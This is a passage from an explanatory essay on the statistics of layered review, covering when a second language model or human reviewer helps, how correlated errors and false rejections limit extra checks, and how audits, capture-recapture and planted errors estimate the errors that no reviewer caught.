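A language model from another company is an easy second reviewer to add, and there is reasonable evidence that it helps. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models from several families check one another's answers on nine tests. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different family, and helped less as the two models' answers became more similar. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers when those answers were their own or came from models in the same family.

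One reason may be that newer models already check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Asking such a model to check again adds little. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may have changed.

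*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared two pairs of reviewers, keeping the number of reviews fixed. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone found about 52% of the errors, and the mixed pair's four-point lead could be chance. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than reviews by the model that wrote the work. Both reviewers in the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and Song did not check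 the matches by hand. The study therefore supports adding a strong, different model, but it can't show whether the benefit comes from the model's strength or from its being different.

Chen came closer to separating them by choosing six models of similar accuracy, from 74% to 86.5%. As mentioned earlier, three different models beat three answers from the best one by 2.7 points. That lead is an average over 60 ways of dividing the data, and it ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points. On a mathematics test where the models' errors were more correlated, the lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Chen describes the benefit as supported in one setting rather than established.

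Variety did harm when the models weren't matched. Chen tried all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, and on a hard multiple-choice test the majority vote was on average ten points less accurate than the trio's best member. Two weaker models that differ from a strong one can outvote it. This is less of a danger in a consensus layer, where a weak reviewer can block a right answer but can't replace it with a wrong one.

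### How extra checks reject right answers

Blocked right answers can still make additional checks harmful. Han's simpler model, in which later checks catch fewer errors, assumed that checks accept every right answer. In a second version, Han lets the true-accept rate β vary from one right answer to another, because a check may repeatedly reject answers that are correct but unusual. After k checks, the odds that an accepted answer is right are

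odds before × E[βᵏ] / E[αᵏ].

In Han's example, half the answers are right before any check. A check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, so passing the first check more than doubles the odds that an answer is right. If checks were independent, adding more would bring the share of right answers among accepted answers close to 100%. The last two columns below apply Han's rates to 10,000 answers.

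| Number of checks | Share of accepted answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 3,333 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 78.7% | 907 | 245 |
| 10 | 75.1% | 276 | 91 |
| 20 | 62.3% | 52 | 32 |

The share peaks at five checks because each check changes the mix of answers that reaches the next one. The remaining wrong answers are increasingly those that would pass almost every check. The remaining right answers are also more likely to pass than those already rejected, but in this example few right answers would pass nearly every check. The fifth check accepts 75.0% of the right answers that reach it and 74.2% of the wrong ones, so it still raises the share slightly. The sixth accepts 76.5% of the right answers and 77.7% of the wrong ones, so it lowers the share.

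Han chose the curves that produce these figures, and other curves would move the peak or remove it. Whatever the curves, a check helps only if it accepts the remaining right answers more often than the remaining wrong ones. A check that performs well on average over all answers may not meet this condition.

Many AI systems respond to a rejection by generating another answer and checking again. If every attempt has the same mix of right and wrong answers, retrying doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are right, which is 78.7% with five checks and 62.3% with twenty. Han suggests that retrying restores the simpler model, because a false rejection then only leads to another attempt. This doesn't follow from Han's formula, which already describes the answers that pass. Lu and colleagues make the same point about a single check, where accuracy with unlimited retries approaches the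 share of accepted answers that are right.

Retrying ensures that every question eventually gets an answer, but it can take many attempts. In Han's example, it takes about nine attempts on average to pass five checks and about 119 to pass twenty. Each new attempt is also another chance for a wrong answer to get through. Retrying improves on these figures only if it makes later answers more likely to be right, for example when the writer learns why the last attempt failed.

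### Three ways to spend the same budget

Suppose two reviewers of kind A have judged the 10,000 items. They agree on 8,650 answers, of which 325 are wrong, and disagree on the other 1,350 items. The team can pay for one more person to review the 8,650 agreed answers. For the same price, it could hire another reviewer of kind A, a more accurate reviewer of kind A who is half as likely to be wrong on each item, or a reviewer of kind B. The table also includes a weaker reviewer of kind B, who is wrong on 65% of the items that are hard for kind B and 15% of the rest.

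| Third reviewer | Error rate | Agreed errors left | New conflicts | Final errors, adjudicator wrong on 5% | Final errors, adjudicator wrong on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 325 | 0 | 393 | 595 |
| Same kind | 10% | 168 | 675 | 269 | 573 |
| Same kind, more accurate | 5% | 84 | 500 | 176 | 454 |
| Different kind | 10% | 18 | 1,175 | 144 | 523 |
| Different kind, weaker | 20% | 50 | 1,975 | 216 | 715 |

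The kind B reviewer makes four times as many mistakes overall as the kind A reviewer, but it leaves fewer agreed errors. This is because it is wrong on only 15% of the 325 items where there is an error to catch, compared with 26% for the kind A reviewer.

But the weaker reviewer also rejects about 1,700 right answers, compared with about 260 for the more accurate one. If the adjudicator gets 20% of conflicts wrong, these rejections lead to so many errors that the team would be better off with no third reviewer. A weaker but different reviewer is therefore the better choice when agreed errors are the main concern and a reliable adjudicator has time for the extra conflicts. Of the two better options, the 10% reviewer of kind B is preferable as long as the adjudicator is wrong on less than about 10% of conflicts.

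Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review makes a similar point about programs. A second method may fail on quite different inputs but be so unreliable that using the better method for both programs works best. Two programs written with mediocre but very different methods can also beat two written with the best method. Teams seldom know enough about their methods to tell in advance which case they are in.

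Variety can also interfere with other safeguards. According to the same review, Boeing decided against separate versions of the software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements, which all the versions would have shared.

### When another reviewer stops helping

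A new reviewer turns some agreed answers into conflicts. The adjudicator corrects a fraction 1−q of the wrong answers among them and spoils a fraction q of the right ones. If the reviewer rejects c wrong answers and w right ones, the final number of errors falls only if c(1−q) is greater than wq, which means that

c / (c + w) > q.

For an added reviewer to help, the share of new conflicts that were really wrong must be higher than the adjudicator's error rate. That share is 48% for the more accurate reviewer, 26% for the one of a different kind, 23% for another of the same kind and 14% for the weaker one. All four help if the adjudicator is wrong on 5% of conflicts.

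Suppose the team chooses the 10% reviewer of kind B and considers adding another. This fourth reviewer would reduce the agreed errors from 18 to two, but would also create about 592 new conflicts, of which only 16 (2.7%) would otherwise have been wrong answers. With an adjudicator who is wrong on 5% of conflicts, total errors would rise from 144 to 157. The team should therefore stop at three reviewers and spend any remaining money on better adjudication.

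A reviewer can pass this test and still not be worth adding. With the same adjudicator, the third reviewer of kind B prevents 249 errors but requires 8,650 judgments and 1,175 adjudications, or about 35 judgments and five adjudications per error prevented. That much work may be justified for drug doses but excessive for survey forms.

Higher stakes can justify more checks, but how many depends on whether the checks share errors. In Han's model without false rejections, making each error ten times as costly justifies about two more independent checks, or roughly 2.4 times as many correlated ones, because each correlated check removes fewer errors. In the example with false rejections, higher stakes never justify a sixth check, even a free one, because it would make the accepted answers less reliable.

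## Estimating the errors that no layer caught

Whether another reviewer is worth adding depends on how many agreed errors remain. The examples so far gave that number, but a real team has only its records of the reviewers' answers, the conflicts and the adjudicator's decisions. In those records, an item where both reviewers agreed on a wrong answer looks the same as one where they agreed on the right answer. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that vote entropy, a common measure of disagreement on a panel, is zero for every unanimous vote, right or wrong.

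### Why the agreement rate is not enough

As the first section showed, the same number of disagreements can occur with few shared errors or many. Suppose two equally accurate reviewers disagree on 1,800 of 10,000 items. They share 100 errors if each is wrong on 10% of the items, and 600 if each is wrong on 15%.

Estimating how many errors annotators (people who label data) agreed on from how often they conflict requires an assumption about how people make mistakes. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) assume that annotators always agree on easy items and that each in effect tosses a coin on the rest. Suppose two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items. The 100 conflicts must all be coin tosses, and since two fair coins match half the time, about 100 of the agreements are probably coin tosses too. At 95% confidence there could be as many as 125,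 or 13.8% of the agreed items. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman call these items noise, not errors. If they have right answers, coin tosses would get half of them wrong, so about 7% of the agreed items could be errors.

To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of the agreed items are noise, two annotators can disagree on at most 33 of 1,000 items. Most researchers would consider 900 agreements a good result, but it falls short of this standard. Five annotators meet it if they all agree on 660 items, because five coin tosses all match only one time in 16.

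In the running example, the coin-toss model implies that 1,800 conflicts come with about 1,800 chance agreements, 900 of them wrong. The independence formula implies only 100 wrong agreements for the same number of conflicts. Both models fit the agreement rate perfectly, so it can't show which is right.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a more general result about using a panel of language models to estimate what share of a set of items is truly "yes". If only the models' answers are known, and their errors can depend on one another in any way, every share from 0% to 100% fits the answers equally well. Information from outside the panel narrows the range. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" on 40% of items, and separate tests show that it gets at least 90% of both the true yeses and the true noes right. By their formula, the share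 of true yeses is then between 33% and 44%.

### The two-proofreader estimate

Suppose one proofreader finds 40 errors in a text, another finds 30, and 24 errors are on both lists. The first proofreader found 24 of the second's 30 errors, or 80%. If the first also found 80% of all the errors, there are 40/0.8 = 50 in total. The two lists contain 46 different errors, so both proofreaders missed about four. In general, if they find a and b errors with c in common, then

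total errors ≈ ab/c

errors missed by both ≈ (a−c)(b−c)/c.

The mathematician George Pólya published this estimate in 1976. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proves that it becomes accurate as the number of errors grows, if the proofreaders work independently and each is equally likely to find any error. With only 50 errors, chance typically moves the estimated total by about three, so when the estimate is four missed errors, the true number could easily be one or seven. The formula gives no answer if the lists share no errors. Someone also has to confirm that the reported errors are real, because false alarms on one list make the estimate too high.

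Biologists know the method as *capture–recapture*, or the Lincoln–Petersen method. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch. Das, Kennedy and Jewell (2021), in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, credit the simplest version to Petersen's 1896 work on plaice. According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, Chandra Sekar and Deming had published Pólya's formula in 1949, and demographers use it to estimate vital events such as births and deaths.

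A review team can use the formula by having two new reviewers separately recheck the answers the first layer agreed on. The table shows what would happen in three versions of the running example from earlier sections. The new reviewers are of the same kind as the first pair, and someone confirms the errors they report.

| | Errors the first pair shared | Found by each new reviewer | On both lists | Estimated missed by both | Actually missed by both |
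|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items equally hard | 100 | 90 | 81 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard and easy items | 325 | 158 | 82 | 71 | 92 |
| 100 blind-spot items | 182 | 74 | 68 | under 1 | 101 |

Shared difficulty makes the estimate too low because the errors on one reviewer's list are mostly the easier ones, which the other reviewer is also likely to find. This overlap makes both reviewers look more thorough than they are. With a blind spot, the estimate would lead the team to conclude that it had found practically everything when 101 errors remained.

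Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, illustrates how much misprints differ in how easy they are to find. Most readers would spot "adn" or "hte" more easily than a misspelling in a long German journal title, and wrong cross-references between equations are harder still. Tierney calculated how many errors would remain after four readings if the chance of finding them varied in this way. When readers found 75% of errors on average, three to four times as many remained as if every error had the same chance of being found. When they found 90%, 11 to 22 times as many remained. Tierney assumed the shape of the variation, so the exact factors matter less than the fact that they were larger for the better readers.

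The estimate can also be too high. In an example from Das and colleagues, two regions have equal populations. One list covers 90% of the people in the first region and 10% in the second, and another list does the reverse. If there are 1,000 people, each list has 500 names and only 90 names are on both, so the formula gives about 2,800. Pairing a spelling expert with a fact-checker would have a similar effect. Applying the formula to each region separately gives the right total, and Tierney likewise suggests sorting errors into categories so that those in each category are about equally easy to find.

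Sorting can't help with errors that nobody finds. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) proposes estimating only the part of a population whose chance of capture is above some threshold. A review team could sensibly do the same and report an estimate only for errors that its reviewers had a reasonable chance of catching. When the reviewers are alike, the two-proofreader estimate is best read as a minimum.

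### Auditing agreed answers

An audit avoids these assumptions by comparing a random sample of agreed answers with a better standard, such as the original records or a later diagnosis. If a share r of the agreed answers is wrong, the chance that n sampled answers include no errors is

(1−r)ⁿ.

If the error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 answers is about 5%. A team that finds none in 300 can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For n answers with no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 answers and a limit of 0.01% takes 30,000. If the team finds one error in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

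A small audit can often show that reviewers' errors are not independent. In the example with hard and easy items, the first pair agrees on 8,650 answers, and a sample of 300 of them would contain about 11 errors. The 95% confidence interval for the total number of errors in the 8,650 would then be about 160 to 560, which excludes the 100 that the independence formula predicts.

It is much harder to confirm that two layers work as well as the formula predicts. If errors are independent, one of the 6,562 surviving answers would be wrong, a rate of 0.015%. To show that the rate is that low, the team would have to check about 20,000 answers and find no errors, and the batch contains only a third that many.

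Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, describe the extreme case of flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

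Engineers hoped to avoid such tests by measuring several less reliable programs and multiplying their failure rates. This works only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can test that. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failure. At these levels, experiments can't establish independence, though they can disprove it. The argument applies less to ordinary review work, where an error rate of one in 1,000 may be good enough and auditing 3,000 answers can establish it.

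An audit can count only the errors that the auditor recognizes. If the auditor recognizes 80% of errors and finds none in 300 answers, the audit shows only that the error rate is below about 1.25%. The auditor will never find errors in a blind spot shared with the reviewers, however large the sample is.

Errors found in a sample of the agreed answers must also be scaled up to represent all of them. Suppose experts review all 1,350 conflicts in the example with hard and easy items, plus a sample of 300 agreed answers. They will find the first reviewer wrong on about 686 of these 1,650 items, or 42%, although the reviewer's true error rate is 10%. The 11 errors in the sample represent about 325 among all 8,650 agreed answers. Adding these to the 675 errors among the conflicts gives 1,000 errors in 10,000 items, which matches the true rate of 10%. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical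 Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) accepts this design but warns that the simple formulas give biased results.

### Planting errors

If no better standard exists, a team can plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. Suppose the reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors and 100 natural ones. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the 100 are about 80% of all natural errors, so about 25 remain. This is capture–recapture again, with the planted errors as the marked animals.

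Planted errors are often easier to find than natural ones, especially after a layer of review has removed the easy natural errors. In the example with hard and easy items, suppose a team plants wrong answers on randomly chosen items and gives the agreed answers to a third reviewer of the same kind. The reviewer finds 90% of the planted errors but only 158 of the 325 natural ones. The team would conclude that about 17 natural errors remain, when about 168 do.

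Han similarly warns that a language model's record of catching other systems' errors doesn't show how well it catches the errors of the system it has to check. In a 2025 study by Tsui, which Han cites, 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors, even though they caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

Errors that previously got through the same layers and were later found through an audit or a complaint make better test items than invented errors. They still exclude errors that nobody has found, so the catch rate measured with them is probably too high.

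### What known errors can show

A collection of real errors can also show whether repeating a check would help. In Han's procedure, a team collects wrong answers from its own system and has the checker judge each one twice. Let m₁ be the share of verdicts that accept a wrong answer and m₂ the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts both times. The correlation between the two verdicts is

ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1−m₁)).

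Suppose the checker judges the same 1,000 wrong answers twice and accepts 300 each time. If the verdicts were independent, it would accept about 90 answers both times. If it accepts 153 both times, the correlation between verdicts, ρ, is 0.3. In Han's simulation with 4,000 wrong answers and a true ρ of 0.30, two verdicts per answer gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave almost exact estimates.

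Blind spots are much harder to identify. Han simulated two checkers that differed only on the hardest tenth of the wrong answers, which one always accepted and the other accepted 97% of the time. With five verdicts per answer, the results were nearly indistinguishable, because an answer with a 97% chance of passing each check passes all five 86% of the time. With 50 verdicts the difference was clear, because such an answer passes all 50 only 22% of the time. The difference therefore matters mainly to teams that expect many more than five checks to remove the last errors.

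This procedure suits programs better than people, who may remember their first verdict. It also measures only how consistently a checker agrees with itself or with similar checkers. To learn whether different reviewers make the same errors, a team has to give them all the same items with known answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, did this with language models that judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their average error correlation was 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.68. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of items, that interval implies that both are wrong on 3.7% to 5.6% of them, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. A few hundred known answers can therefore rule out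 independence, but they leave the size of the overlap uncertain.

The answer key need not be perfect. When Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of the known answers for another panel, the estimated correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. A key with the same mistakes as the judges would do more harm, because their shared errors would count as correct.

Hossain and colleagues also show why a team should count items instead of votes. Ten judges who each compare the same 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but these contain far less information than 1,000 independent observations. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, the difference was statistically significant when the test treated votes as independent but not when it counted pairs.

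The share of items that every reviewer gets wrong limits what voting can achieve. In the study of 67 models described earlier, Chen uses the lower end of the confidence interval for this all-wrong rate, which was 3.0% on one mathematics test. At that rate, no vote, and no program that picks one model's answer for each question, could be right on more than 97.0% of questions like those on the test. The best single model scored 83.6%, so combining models could add at most 13.4 percentage points.

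That is a ceiling, and actual results may fall well below it. On another set of questions, always picking a right answer when one was available would have beaten the best model by 4.4 points, but the best of the four selection programs that Chen tested achieved only 9% of that gain. For a consensus layer, the upper end of the interval is more useful. It was 8.1% on the mathematics test, so requiring all 67 models to agree would let wrong answers through on at most about 8% of such questions.

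### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Some methods try to work out each reviewer's accuracy from the pattern of disagreements alone. The best known is the Dawid–Skene method, from 1979. It assumes that once we know an item's true answer, one reviewer's verdict tells us nothing more about another's. A simple version shows how this works. Suppose reviewers are wrong equally often on true yeses and true noes, and let A be the share of items on which two of them agree. If their errors are independent and their error rates are p₁ and p₂, then

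2A − 1 = (1−2p₁)(1−2p₂).

Three reviewers form three pairs, which give three equations, enough to find the three error rates. If every pair agrees on 82% of items, the agreement rate A is 0.82 and 2A − 1 is 0.64. For an error rate p, 1 − 2p must then be 0.8 or −0.8, so either every reviewer is wrong on 10% of items or every reviewer is wrong on 90%. To choose between these, the team has to assume that the reviewers are right more than half the time.

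This method badly underestimates errors when reviewers find the same items difficult, because the extra agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. In the example with hard and easy items, each pair agrees on 86.5% of items, which gives an estimated error rate of 7.3% when the true rate is 10%. The method would then predict 53 agreed errors between two reviewers, when there are 325.

When errors are nearly independent, such methods can work well. Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, trained programs to predict from census records whether people had jobs, giving each program different records and different facts about each person. Three of them agreed on 8,776 of 20,000 records and were wrong on 279 of those. Without using the true answers, the method estimated 257 errors. It overestimated the errors for one answer (169 instead of 144) and underestimated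 them for the other (88 instead of 135), so the total was close partly because these mistakes offset each other.

Corrada-Emmanuel's method can also sometimes detect that errors were not independent. Its solution contains a square root, and if the result is not a ratio of whole numbers, the errors in that sample were not exactly independent. But a result that is a ratio of whole numbers doesn't prove independence. The test is probably also too sensitive, because chance alone will usually prevent exact independence in a finite sample.

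The FDA guidance warns that the assumptions behind models of this kind are often difficult to verify, and that models which fit the data equally well can give very different estimates. It recommends reporting results for several models. For the 1,800 conflicts in the running example, the team would report estimates of both 100 and 900 agreed errors, a range wide enough to show that it needs an audit.

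### A short audit procedure

1. Save each reviewer's answer before any discussion, along with the final answer. Without the separate answers, nobody can measure how far the errors overlap.
2. Draw 300 agreed answers at random from each batch and mix them with the conflicts, with nothing to mark them as agreed.
3. Check them against a source that the reviewers did not use. Have a second expert confirm every answer that the first one overturns.
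4. Multiply the errors found by the number of agreed answers and divide by 300. Report the upper limit as well, particularly if the audit found no errors.
5. Record the cause of each confirmed error, and keep the items as tests for future reviewers. Before adding a layer, try it on these errors and on a sample of right answers. Use the results to estimate what share of the new conflicts would be real errors, and add the layer only if that share is higher than the adjudicator's error rate.
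6. Combine audits from different batches only while the reviewers, instructions and type of item stay the same. Ten audits of 300 without an error lower the limit from 1% to 0.1%, but a new model or a revised form means starting again.
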